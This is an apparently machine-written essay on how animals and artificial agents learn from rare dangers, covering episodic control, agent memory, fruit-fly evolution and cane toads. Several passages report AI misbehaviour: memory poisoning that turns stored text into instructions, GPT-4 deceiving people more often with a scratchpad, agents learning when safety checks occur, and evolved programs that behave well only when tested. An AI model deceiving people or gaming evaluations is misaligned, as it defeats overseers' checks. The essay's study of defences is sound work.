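Suppose a mouse is deciding whether to cross a clearing and remembers three earlier crossings. Staying at home is worth 0.

| Remembered crossing | Value | Distance from present situation | Weight | Contribution to estimate |
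|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a few seeds | 3 | 1 | 73% | 2.2 |
| Found many seeds | 5 | 2 | 18% | 0.9 |
| Narrowly escaped an owl | −100 | 3 | 8% | −8.2 |

The estimate is about −5, so the mouse stays at home. The owl attack is the least similar of the three memories and has only 8% of the weight, but the loss was large enough to make the estimate negative.

A conventional deep learning agent may miss this. Pritzel and colleagues note that several widely used methods require clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. With clipping, the mouse's three crossings would count as 1, 1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the mouse would value a fourth crossing at 0.07, so it would cross again.

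The estimate also depends heavily on how similarity falls with distance. If the mouse used a bell-shaped curve, e^(−d²/2), the owl attack would have a weight of only 1.5%, and crossing would be worth about 1.8. Pritzel and colleagues chose the slower decline because it made their agent more robust when all its memories were of distant situations. The formula doesn't determine which curve is right for a new danger. An animal's inherited sense of which features matter, such as size or speed, could help with that choice.

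Lengyel and Dayan doubt that brains do exactly this calculation, because people find it hard to recall several closely related episodes without bias. The formula may still be useful for machines, which can search a large store of memories quickly.

### What episodic control gained in video games

Blundell, Uria and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) tested these ideas on Atari games in *Model-Free Episodic Control*. They gave an agent a table of situations and actions, with the highest total reward that had ever followed each pair. In a new situation, the agent averaged the values of the most similar entries. Because Atari games are repetitive, between 10% and 60% of the situations the agent met matched earlier ones exactly, compared with fewer than 0.1% in three-dimensional mazes.

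The agent still learned quickly in the mazes. In one, it collected apples and avoided lemons, which carried a small penalty. It needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that took a conventional agent over 40 million. In a harder maze with rare rewards, it eventually learned a profitable strategy, while the conventional agent never did. But it fell behind conventional agents on the simplest maze and on two of the five Atari games.

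Pritzel and colleagues improved the method by training a neural network to judge which situations were similar. They tested it on 57 games. Each score in the table is the median across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's performance. Prioritised Replay is a conventional method that trains more often on the most informative past experiences.

| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | Prioritised Replay |
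|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% |

Forty million frames is about 185 hours of play. Blundell and colleagues suggest that conventional agents catch up because they generalise to situations unlike any they have seen, while an episodic agent depends on memories of similar situations. This seriously limits an episodic agent's ability to handle new kinds of threats.

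These results show that the agents learn faster about rewards, but their designs could handle danger badly. In Blundell's agent, a stored value can never fall. If crossing a clearing once gave a reward of 5 and later nearly killed the agent, the table would still contain 5. Blundell and colleagues warn that this makes the agent strongly risk-seeking when outcomes vary by chance. Pritzel's agent can lower a stored value, but when its memory is full, it overwrites the episode that has gone longest without a similar situation coming up. An agent that avoids a dangerous place could therefore lose its memory of the danger.

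Later designs combine memory of single events with other ways of choosing actions. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) adds habits and a form of planning based on stored sequences. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add background knowledge to each memory, on the grounds that people also interpret events as they store them.

### Language-model agents that store their failures

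An agent built on a language model can write down what went wrong and read its notes before the next attempt. Early tests, such as those in Noah Shinn and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), mostly let the agent retry the same task. Their results show that the notes help it correct a mistake, but not that they help with an unfamiliar problem.

In 2025, Siru Ouyang and colleagues tested a system called ReasoningBank on a stream of different tasks. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote a short general lesson from the result. On 187 online shopping tasks, the agent completed about 47% when it learned only from successes and about 50% when it also learned from failures, a gain of roughly six tasks. An older system that stored successful routines did slightly worse when the researchers added failures, so an agent has to extract useful lessons from its failures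 as well as store them.

ReasoningBank also helped on websites from unfamiliar subject areas, which is better evidence of transfer. But these were still ordinary web tasks, where many of the same lessons apply, such as checking every page of a list. Failing such a task also does the agent no lasting harm, so the tests don't show whether it could learn enough from one near disaster.

Memories can also make agents worse. Zidi Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce output very similar to the stored output, even if it was wrong. Mistakes could then enter memory and spread to later tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experience from harmless tasks reduced the safety of agents that used websites or acted in simulated physical settings. A lesson that helps an agent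 finish ordinary tasks may leave out the conditions under which following it is safe.

### Learning defences from a few attacks

Developers can also learn from single events and use them to improve a system. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues studied how to block new ways of getting language models to produce harmful answers. They took a few observed examples, had a model generate many variations, and used these to update the defences, rather than trying to anticipate every attack. After one example of each type of attack, their best method reduced the success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold on altered versions.

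In 2025, Anthropic described a similar practice among the safeguards for one of its models. It generates artificial attacks resembling those it has discovered and trains a new filter on them. This treats a new threat as the first of a family, so it helps less when the next attack has little in common with the last one. It also requires that somebody notice the first attack and that the damage be survivable. In this respect it is closer to how a lineage learns than to how a mouse does, because one user or organisation may suffer the attack that leads to a filter protecting the others.

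### When the wrong lesson spreads

A memory of danger can spread to harmless things that look similar. In 2010, Shmuel Lissek and colleagues taught people that a ring of a certain size predicted a shock, then showed them rings of other sizes. Healthy volunteers extended their fear only to the most similar ring, while people with panic disorder extended it to rings that differed three times as much from the original.

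More severe harm can also broaden fear. In 2015, Supriya Ghosh and Sumantra Chattarji trained rats with two tones, only one of which signalled a shock. After weak shocks, the rats mainly feared the dangerous tone, but after stronger shocks they feared both. The similarity formula also broadens fear as harm increases. In the mouse example, the owl attack keeps the mouse at home if it lies within a distance of about 4.9. With a loss of 10 instead of 100, that distance would be only about 1.5.

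Broad fear can be sensible when an animal doesn't know which feature of an attack mattered, but it also makes the animal avoid many harmless things. Similarly, a filter trained on a few attacks may block harmless requests that resemble them.

A single episode can also be unrepresentative. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from a neighbour's apartment. When the owner later asks for cookies, the robot walks into the apartment to get sugar, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. More memories would help only if they included occasions when permission mattered.

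Memories can even be false. In 2013, Steve Ramirez and colleagues marked the hippocampal cells that were active while mice explored a box. They later reactivated those cells with light while shocking the mice in a different box. The mice then froze in the first box, though they had never been shocked there.

Through memory poisoning, an attacker may be able to influence what a software agent stores, which no owl can do to a mouse. A false record could make the agent trust something dangerous or avoid something useful, and it may have no effect until a related task comes up much later. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the stored information need not look harmful. A statement that is harmless as a record of a website's contents becomes dangerous if the agent later treats it as an instruction.

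Removing the false record may not undo the damage, because the agent may already have turned it into a general rule or shared it with other agents. Chen and colleagues assembled 683 papers on this and related problems. They found much more evidence on blocking bad memories than on repairing everything derived from them or on whether repairs last once the agent resumes learning.

### DeChant's case for limits on agent memory

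DeChant argues that episodic memory creates risks even without an attacker. An agent that remembers what it has done and what it has told people can maintain a more complicated deception. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure in a simulated task, deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. The result is only suggestive, because a scratchpad is a crude substitute for memory. An agent might also retain private information, learn when safety checks usually happen, or combine old episodes into plans that nobody predicted.

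The same records could help people monitor an agent and work out why it acted as it did. DeChant therefore proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should be in a form that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

The fourth principle is meant to stop an agent from making its performance look better by changing the record of what it did. It would not stop memory poisoning if the false information entered through normal experience. It also makes it harder for an agent to correct an episode it misunderstood, although the agent could keep the original and ask a user to add a correction. As Chen and colleagues point out, a rule derived from an episode can remain after the episode is deleted. DeChant's paper proposes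 research and contains no experiment, so it is unclear how much less useful these principles would make an agent.

Unlike an individual animal, a machine could be given memories of events it never experienced. DeChant suggests that users could insert records of undesirable actions, so that an agent recognises when it is starting to do something similar. The agent could then learn from a disaster without having to survive it. This would work only if somebody already knew about the danger and the agent recognised the resemblance.

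## Evolution repeated in the laboratory and in simulation

The monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers already had this bias when researchers tested them. Natural selection plausibly explains the bias, but nobody observed it evolving. Biologists can observe evolution in animals that breed quickly. In experimental evolution, they keep some populations under conditions that should favour a trait and others under ordinary conditions, then compare the descendants. This can show selection producing a learning ability or an evolved prior. Simulations apply the same method to artificial agents, over more generations but in much simpler worlds.

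### Fruit flies that evolved to learn faster

Fruit flies can breed two weeks after the egg is laid, and females have to choose where to lay their eggs. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, used this choice to select for learning ability. They started with descendants of 2,000 wild flies from Basel and set up eight experimental and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation.

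In every generation, the flies spent nine hours with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh dishes without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter tended to leave more descendants. The researchers alternated the bitter jelly between generations, so a fixed preference for one fruit would have helped in one generation and hurt in the next. Control flies went through the same routine without quinine.

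At first, the bitter taste of quinine had no detectable effect on where flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the control flies. At generation 23, both groups had the same preferences when tested without prior exposure to quinine, so the difference came from learning. Mery and Kawecki estimated that better learning would by then have given the experimental flies a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness under the conditions of the experiment.

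The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. One 45-minute session on bitter fruit changed their later choices, while control flies needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 minutes for orange. After 315 minutes, both groups avoided the bitter fruit equally, which suggests that the selected flies did not simply find quinine more unpleasant. When both groups trained for 225 minutes, the selected flies still avoided the bitter fruit three hours later, but the control flies had stopped within two.

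The improvement extended beyond orange and pineapple to apple and tomato, which had played no part in the flies' selection. *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* (Kawecki, 2010) describes a test that differed much more from the original task. Flies smelled an odour while a machine shook their tube, and later chose between that odour and another. The selected flies were better at avoiding the odour that had come with the shaking. After repeated training, they also remembered it better a day later, although selection had only required them to remember for about six hours.

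So selection on one narrow task improved a fairly general ability. However, all these tests required flies to learn that a smell or taste predicts something unpleasant. The flies disliked quinine from the start, laying less than 2% of their eggs on jelly that contained it. Selection made them quicker to learn what predicts a known harm but didn't help them recognise new harms.

### What better learning costs

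Better learning might make flies worse at something else, which could explain why wild flies have not already evolved it even though flies can do so within a year. Some selection experiments can't show whether such a trade-off would stop better learning from evolving. For example, *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that parasitic wasps learned better within ten generations, but the researchers bred only from wasps that chose the correct colour. Mery and Kawecki instead let flies compete to leave eggs, so a fly that learned well but laid few eggs would have had little advantage.

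Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether larvae from populations selected for learning were weaker competitors. He put 10 eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with 10 eggs from a white-eyed strain. With plenty of food, selected and control larvae did equally well. When food was scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but selected flies only about 55%. Crossing different selected populations did not make their larvae more competitive, so inbreeding was probably not the cause. The larvae had never done the learning task, so the disadvantage seems to come with the ability itself. Using the ability also had a drawback, since flies that had to learn every day laid fewer eggs.

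Learning ability also trades off against lifespan. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) studied the same selected populations and found that females' lives were 15% shorter than those of control females, and males' lives 10% shorter than those of control males. Flies from other populations that had evolved to age more slowly learned poorly. Flies that evolved to grow on very poor food also learned poorly, but researchers found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites.

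These trade-offs help explain why animals are not better learners, but machines may not face them. A larva has to divide scarce food between its brain and the rest of its body, whereas an engineer can often give a program more memory without weakening its other abilities.

### Selecting for particular associations

Prepared learning is specific to certain associations, so a general improvement in learning can't explain it. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested whether prepared learning evolves when one kind of cue is more reliable than another. Flies could use either colour or odour to predict which jelly contained quinine. The researchers varied the reliability of each cue separately, so that only odour was reliable in some populations and only colour in others.

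After 40 generations, flies learned best about the cue that had been reliable for their ancestors. In populations where only odour had been reliable, flies became more sensitive to the connection between odour and quinine and less sensitive to the one between colour and quinine. This is the most direct evidence that selection can produce a bias like the one that leads rats to associate illness with food. In a news item from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Dunlap called earlier explanations of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", because researchers had come up with them only after seeing the results.

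Because of this loss of sensitivity, flies from the odour populations would probably be slower than their ancestors to learn to avoid a new danger with a distinctive colour but no distinctive smell. An adversary could exploit this by changing its smell but not its colour. Researchers can no longer test this on the original flies, because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it closed during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*.

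An earlier experiment tested Stephens's rule about when to inherit a response and when to learn it. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), Dunlap-Lehtilä reports that whether learning evolved over 30 generations depended on the combination of how reliable a fly's experience was and how constant the best choice remained. But Mery found that flies evolved to learn better even when the same fruit was the right choice in every generation.

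### How learning can help or hinder evolution

Learning can also affect which inborn responses evolve. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how in a simple simulation. Each simulated animal had 20 connections in its brain, and each connection could be on or off. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful. An animal with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection could not approach that combination gradually.

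Hinton and Nowlan then allowed genes to leave some connections undecided. An animal could try up to 1,000 random settings of those connections during its life, and it had more offspring the sooner it found the right combination. At the start, each connection had a 50% chance of being undecided, a 25% chance of being correct and a 25% chance of being wrong. About three animals in a population of 1,000 therefore had no wrong connections (0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%). If one of them had ten undecided connections, it had a 62% chance of finding the right combination. Among its descendants, those with more correct connections from birth found it sooner and had more offspring. Over the generations, wrong connections almost disappeared, but many connections stayed undecided because animals could learn them quickly.

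The simulated animals could make hundreds of mistakes without harm, which is unrealistic for dangerous situations. If each wrong guess carried a 1% risk of death, fewer than 1% of animals would survive 500 of them. The model therefore applies better to skills an animal can practise safely, such as finding a route to shelter, than to learning which snakes are venomous.

In 2004, Mery and Kawecki tested how learning affects the evolution of inborn preferences in real flies. In every generation, they bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. In half of the populations, the flies first had a chance to learn that the other fruit was bitter. Compared with populations that had no such chance, these evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange when selected for orange, but a stronger one for pineapple when selected for pineapple.

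Kawecki hypothesises that the flies' starting preferences explain the difference. Before selection, they laid about 57% of their eggs on orange. When flies already tended to choose correctly, learning would have made their behaviour more alike, so selection would have had less effect on the genetic differences between them. When most flies started with the wrong preference, those with only a weak bias would have changed their behaviour most, making the genetic differences matter more. If he is right, learning could help a population survive a new threat but slow the evolution of an inborn defence against it.

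### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

An animal that dies can't learn from its death. Evolution can, however, make earlier events feel bad, such as seeing a predator nearby. In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed a general way to think about such internal rewards. They distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which evolution, or a designer, judges its whole life. The best reward is then

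R* = argmax_R E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward R, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. In words, R* is the reward that produces the fittest agents on average.

An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan could use fitness as its reward, but a limited agent can do better with a different reward. In one of the simulated worlds, fitness depended only on the time the agent spent not hungry, but the agent couldn't eat when it was thirsty. An agent rewarded only for not being hungry had to learn indirectly that drinking was useful. The best reward also favored not being thirsty, although drinking didn't directly increase fitness.

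Fear may work in a similar way, by punishing an animal for being close to danger while it still has time to learn. This gives engineers a reason to add an intrinsic reward for caution even if they care only about the final outcome. But the best reward depends on which environments are used to calculate average performance. An agent rewarded for drinking because water was always safe would be worse off in a world where the water was poisoned.

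### Fear in simulated prey

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards directly. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, a preprint, instead let rewards evolve through births and deaths. Their simulated world is a walled square where up to 450 prey look for food and up to 50 predators hunt them. Each newborn has a random neural network and must learn how to move through reinforcement learning. Unlike the agents of Lindström and colleagues, which inherited preferences for particular options, these animals inherit only four numbers that determine their rewards. The reward for a prey animal at each step is

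r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act f + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred.

Here n is the number of food items it has just eaten, and f is how hard it is moving, as a share of the maximum. s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for out of sight to 1 for touching. The four inherited weights begin near zero and mutate from parent to child. Kanagawa and Doya count a negative w_pred as fear. For example, if w_pred is −20, a predator with a closeness of 0.5 lowers the prey's reward by 1 at every step.

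Each run lasted about 10 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey. The results depended on the predators, the food supply and the kind of danger:

| Conditions | What evolved in the prey |
|---|---|
| Standard predators | Fear was dominant in three of five runs, and attraction to predators in the other two |
| Predators with larger mouths | Stronger fear and more attraction to other prey |
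| Less food | About the same fear, but less attraction to other prey |
| More food | Most prey were attracted to predators |
| Stationary pits instead of predators | Attraction to pits in all five runs where the agents survived |

In the two standard runs where most prey were attracted to predators, the prey also evolved a strong attraction to one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups made individual escape less necessary. In one of the other runs, the prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in larger groups and one that turned away from predators more strongly. The two coexisted for a long time before the fearful lineage became more numerous.

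The result with more food is less certain, because extinctions were so common that Kanagawa and Doya could use only 5 of 13 runs. The result with pits arose because food collected around them, so approaching them was often worthwhile despite the danger. Each fall used up 10 units of energy, and prey needed about 20 to 30 to reproduce, but some prey survived three or four falls.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting has an important role in the evolution of fear, but their comparison of predators with pits doesn't isolate hunting. Besides staying still, the pits were less deadly than the predators, never grew in number, and had food around them. An experiment with pits as deadly as the predators, or with food kept away from the edges, could show which difference mattered.

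Unlike real animals, the simulated prey also had sensors that distinguished predators from everything else from birth, so evolution only had to determine how unpleasant a predator should be. If the sensors didn't detect a new kind of hunter, even a strong fear of predators wouldn't protect the prey, and they would be in the same position as island bandicoots facing dogs.

### Robots and networks with unfamiliar damage

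Some engineers have tested artificial agents on problems that were not part of the process that produced the agents. The best-known tests date from before 2025, so they are evidence about the methods but not about the limits of current machines.

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues tested a six-legged robot that could recover from damage. They first used an evolutionary program to find about 13,000 ways for an undamaged robot to walk in simulation, chosen to vary in how much each leg touched the ground. The program stored these gaits in a map, along with the speed of each one.

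The researchers then damaged the real robot in five ways, including breaking or removing legs. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the actual speed and updated its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until it had tried a gait at least 90% as fast as the highest speed it still predicted for any gait. It took less than two minutes to find a way to keep walking. A robotic arm using the same method adapted to 14 kinds of joint damage.

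The robot didn't need to diagnose the damage, because some gaits in its map hardly used the broken leg. Testing this varied set of gaits let a single robot do something like the diversifying and filtering that Lehman and colleagues attribute to whole lineages. But unlike a mouse facing an owl, the robot could safely try a bad gait and measure the result immediately.

In 2020, Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved rules for learning instead of fixed connections. In their simulated four-legged robot, every connection had its own version of the rule

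Δw = η(A oᵢoⱼ + B oᵢ + C oⱼ + D),

where Δw is the change in the strength of the connection, and oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the two neurons it joins. Evolution set η, A, B, C and D. The connections started with random strengths each time, and the rules then adjusted them as the robot moved, without any reward signal.

Najarro and Risi evolved learning rules on an undamaged robot and one with a damaged front leg, then tested them on a robot whose other front leg was damaged. With this new damage, the robot with learning rules travelled about 450 units, compared with about 70 for a robot whose evolved connections stayed fixed. With no damage, the robot with fixed connections travelled about 1,600 units and the one with learning rules about 1,050. The ability to adapt therefore reduced performance in familiar conditions, as caution does in many of the mathematical models.

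Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) looked at how much an animal could inherit. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, so it takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. With around 100 trillion connections, a complete wiring list would be about 600,000 times too large for the genome. Because of this limit, which the researchers call the genomic bottleneck, the genome must contain compact rules for building the brain.

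They imitated this with a small neural network, the "genome", that generates the connections of a much larger one. The genome could be hundreds of times smaller than the large network, which still performed well on some tasks before any training of its own. On more complex problems, this compression also helped networks learn new tasks and data, possibly because a small genome can store general patterns but not every detail of past tasks. These were standard machine-learning tests without any serious danger, so they show that compact inheritance can help with new learning but don't test whether it helps with survival.

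None of these tests involved the hardest grade of novelty. Damage to the left leg closely resembles damage to the right leg, and the selected flies that learned about tomatoes were still avoiding quinine. Cully's robot faced a wider range of damage, but its goal of walking quickly never changed, and its map already contained suitable gaits. The broken legs also didn't adapt to the robot's attempts to walk. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, predators evolved along with the prey, but the researchers didn't then release a different kind of predator. Releasing one would be a much closer test of whether evolved fear helps with a new threat.

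### When simulated evolution exploits the test

Selection in a computer favours whatever scores well, even if the score doesn't measure what the researchers wanted. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this from researchers.

Charles Ofria studied small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to prevent mutations from making them reproduce faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it separately and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. This seemed to work for a while, but then reproduction sped up again. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever their inputs matched those used in the test, so they passed it and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

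Ofria changed the test so that its inputs looked like those in the main population. Some programs then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so they still had a chance of passing. This behavior spread because the programs that passed left more copies, not because they understood the test.

The same could happen if engineers bred artificial agents for caution. An agent that was careful only in situations resembling the test would score as well as one that was careful everywhere. Engineers could reserve some dangers for a final test, but if they repeatedly changed the agents after seeing the results, those dangers would become part of the selection too. An animal's fear can also fail in a new situation, but its ancestors passed it on by surviving and reproducing among real predators, not by scoring well in a separate test.

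## What happens in the wild when a new threat arrives

In 1935, agricultural officials released cane toads, a South American species, in Queensland to control beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads have since spread across northern Australia. They are so poisonous that biting a single adult can kill a large predator. Because the toads reach different areas at different times, biologists can compare predators that live with them to predators of the same species that have never encountered one.

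The northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial, has suffered especially badly. It attacks toads as if they were the frogs it eats. Quoll populations have shrunk by more than 75% since the toads arrived, according to Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads*.

### Why an old rule fails on toads

Australia has no native toads, and the cane toad's toxins are very different from those of native frogs. Animals that looked and moved like frogs were usually safe for a quoll's ancestors to eat. The cane toad is dangerous to quolls because it resembles a frog so closely. A quoll that eats one makes much the same mistake as the neural network that classed a strange mushroom as food because of its cap.

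A small toad carries too little poison to kill a large predator, so an animal that ate one would fall ill and could learn to avoid toads, as Garcia and Koelling's rats learned to avoid sweet water. But Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*, point out that very large toads dominate the front of the invasion. Most big predators therefore meet a large toad first and die before they can learn to avoid toads.

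Some animals are cautious enough to avoid this. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that around 40% of monitor lizards from areas without toads refused to eat a toad's leg but readily ate other food. Female quolls tend to sniff large unfamiliar frogs first, while males often attack at once. This comes closer to showing that hesitation saves lives than any test with egg cartons does, but male quolls are also more active, so they may meet toads sooner and more often.

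### Teaching predators to avoid toads

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) tested whether one bad meal could protect quolls from toads. They gave 31 captive-raised young quolls a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, laced with a chemical that causes nausea. Another 31 quolls were not given a toad. The researchers then fitted all 62 with radio collars and released them where toads were common.

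Daily "apparent survival" is the estimated chance that a quoll alive one day was still alive and in the area the next. Small daily differences add up quickly, as the last column shows.

| Group | Daily apparent survival | Same rate over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained females | 0.94 | 54% |
| Untrained females | 0.84 | 17% |
| Trained males | 0.88 | 28% |
| Untrained males | 0.58 | 0.4% |

Actual survival was higher than these estimates, which count some quolls that wandered off as losses. O'Donnell and colleagues found only 5 of the 17 untrained males dead, all poisoned by toads. Toads also killed two trained males, which had perhaps learned to avoid small toads but not large ones. The researchers confirmed no toad poisoning among females in either group, so it is less clear why training seemed to help the females.

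Training does not always carry over from a cage to the wild. Ward-Fear and colleagues fed eight captured monitor lizards a sausage containing toad flesh and a nausea-inducing chemical, and gave eight others chicken necks. Two days later, the trained lizards showed almost no interest in a live toad behind mesh, but after release they survived no better than the others. Over 60 days, toads killed seven of the 16 lizards, and a lizard's interest in the caged toad did not predict how long the lizard would live.

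The team had more success when it offered small live toads to lizards already hunting in the wild. Nine of 16 trained lizards survived longer than 110 days, compared with one of 31 untrained lizards. The two experiments took place at different sites and times, so the bait may not be the only reason the second went better. Still, a live toad has the movement, smell and shape that the lizard will meet again, while a sausage has only some of these.

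In a larger trial published in 2024, Georgia Ward-Fear and colleagues tried to get whole predator populations to meet young toads before adult ones. They chose seven areas in the Kimberley region that toads were about to reach, and released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads in three of them, according to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*. Remote cameras recorded lizards before and after the adult toads arrived. Lizard populations at untreated sites fell by up to 94%. At treated sites, they ended at 35% to 140% of their earlier level, according to Molloy (2024), in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*.

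There were only three treated sites, and their results varied widely. But the method may sustain itself, because toads that settle in an area produce young that the next generation of lizards can learn from.

Baits have also worked on freshwater crocodiles. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that placed 2,395 toad carcasses along four gorge systems, with the poison removed and a chemical that causes nausea added. The crocodiles soon avoided toad baits but went on eating chicken. The researchers say the baiting prevented all crocodile deaths where toads were just arriving and cut deaths by 95% where toads had been present for a couple of years, as reported in Scimex's *Training crocodiles to stop eating cane toads can save their lives*.

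Wild quoll populations did not benefit when researchers used baits to teach them to avoid cane toads. Indigo, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, report baiting three populations and leaving four untreated. After toads arrived, the untreated populations fell by 65% and the treated ones by 94%. The researchers had not assigned populations to treatment at random, so the treated sites may simply have been worse places to live. The dose may also have been too low. In their trials, most quolls lost their aversion within 120 days, so the baits would not protect most of them if toads arrived later than that. Clark (2025), in *Dambimangari rangers recognised for Indigenous-led science teaching quolls to avoid cane toads*, reports that rangers and ecologists were still testing baits on the Kimberley coast in late 2025.

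### Quolls that inherit the right response

A few quoll populations in Queensland have lived with toads for 70 years or more. Kelly and Phillips (2017) found in *Get smart* that these quolls spend less time investigating a toad than other prey and do not attack it. Quolls from areas without toads vary in their response, and many attack.

Kelly and Phillips (2019), in *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial*, tested whether the Queensland quolls had inherited their avoidance of toads by breeding quolls in captivity and raising all the young in the same conditions. Young with parents from toad areas were much less likely to eat toad than young with parents from elsewhere. Young with one parent from each group behaved much like those with two parents from toad areas, so the trait may be dominant, meaning that one copy of the relevant gene or genes is enough.

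This is some of the best evidence that a lineage can evolve a prior against a kind of threat it had never faced. But it took decades, and most populations that met toads died out or collapsed before evolving anything similar.

Conservationists hope to speed this up by moving toad-avoiding quolls into populations that toads have not yet reached. In 2017, researchers released 54 quolls, including both types and their hybrids, on an island with toads. *No outbreeding depression in a trial of targeted gene flow* (2020) reports that the share of the genome from toad-avoiding quolls rose from 29.4% in the released animals to 40.2% in the first generation born there. Selection would produce such a rise, but chance can also shift gene frequencies a long way in a tiny population. A year after the release, the researchers estimated that only 16 quolls were left. Toads had killed some, and fire, a cyclone,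 other predators and poor breeding also kept numbers down.

### Inheritance, learning and luck

Predators in areas with toads may avoid eating them for at least three reasons. They may have inherited an aversion, they may have learned one, or they may remain because they happened to dislike toads when the toads arrived.

Deaths alone could make the monitor lizards look as if they had learned to avoid toads. Suppose 40% of the lizards in a district refuse toads before any arrive, and the toads then kill all the others. Researchers surveying the district a year later would find that every lizard refuses toads, although none has learned to. If the preference isn't heritable, the next generation will be as vulnerable as before.

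This affects how to interpret the failed quoll trial. In an earlier report, *Can we mitigate cane toad impacts on northern quolls?*, Webb, Legge and colleagues cited a long-term study in Kakadu National Park as showing that each generation of quolls learns to avoid toads. They suggested that one round of baiting could therefore be enough. Indigo and colleagues suspect that studies reporting long-lasting effects of training had detected an inborn aversion. If they are right, managers would have to keep baiting, or move quolls that carry the genes for that aversion.

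Other species seem to have come to avoid toads in different ways. *Adjusting to a toxic invader* (2010) concludes that marbled frogs survive alongside toads mainly because they quickly learn not to eat them. For black snakes, evolution is the more likely explanation. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine found that snakes from areas with toads resist the poison better and are less inclined to eat toads. They could not teach snakes from other areas to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses of poison did not make those snakes more resistant.

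The evidence often fits more than one explanation. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles developed an aversion to toads in less than eight years. Freshwater crocodiles take longer than that to mature, so new generations can't have contributed much. The crocodiles may have learned to avoid toads, or the toads may have killed the crocodiles most willing to eat them. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that rainbowfish from waters with toads attacked toad tadpoles less than other fish did, even after months in captivity. They could have inherited this caution or learned it before they were captured. They also attacked fewer harmless native tadpoles, so their caution makes them miss some safe food.

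An animal can happen to resist a poison it has never encountered. Some Australian bluetongue lizards eat mother-of-millions, an introduced plant that contains a toxin from the same family as the toad's. Scudellari's *Behavior Brief* describes research showing that these lizards also largely resist toad poison, a protection that doesn't depend on fear or memory.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to follow marked individuals through their first encounters with the threat and raise survivors' offspring away from it, but few field studies do both.

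### Prey that fail to recognise a predator

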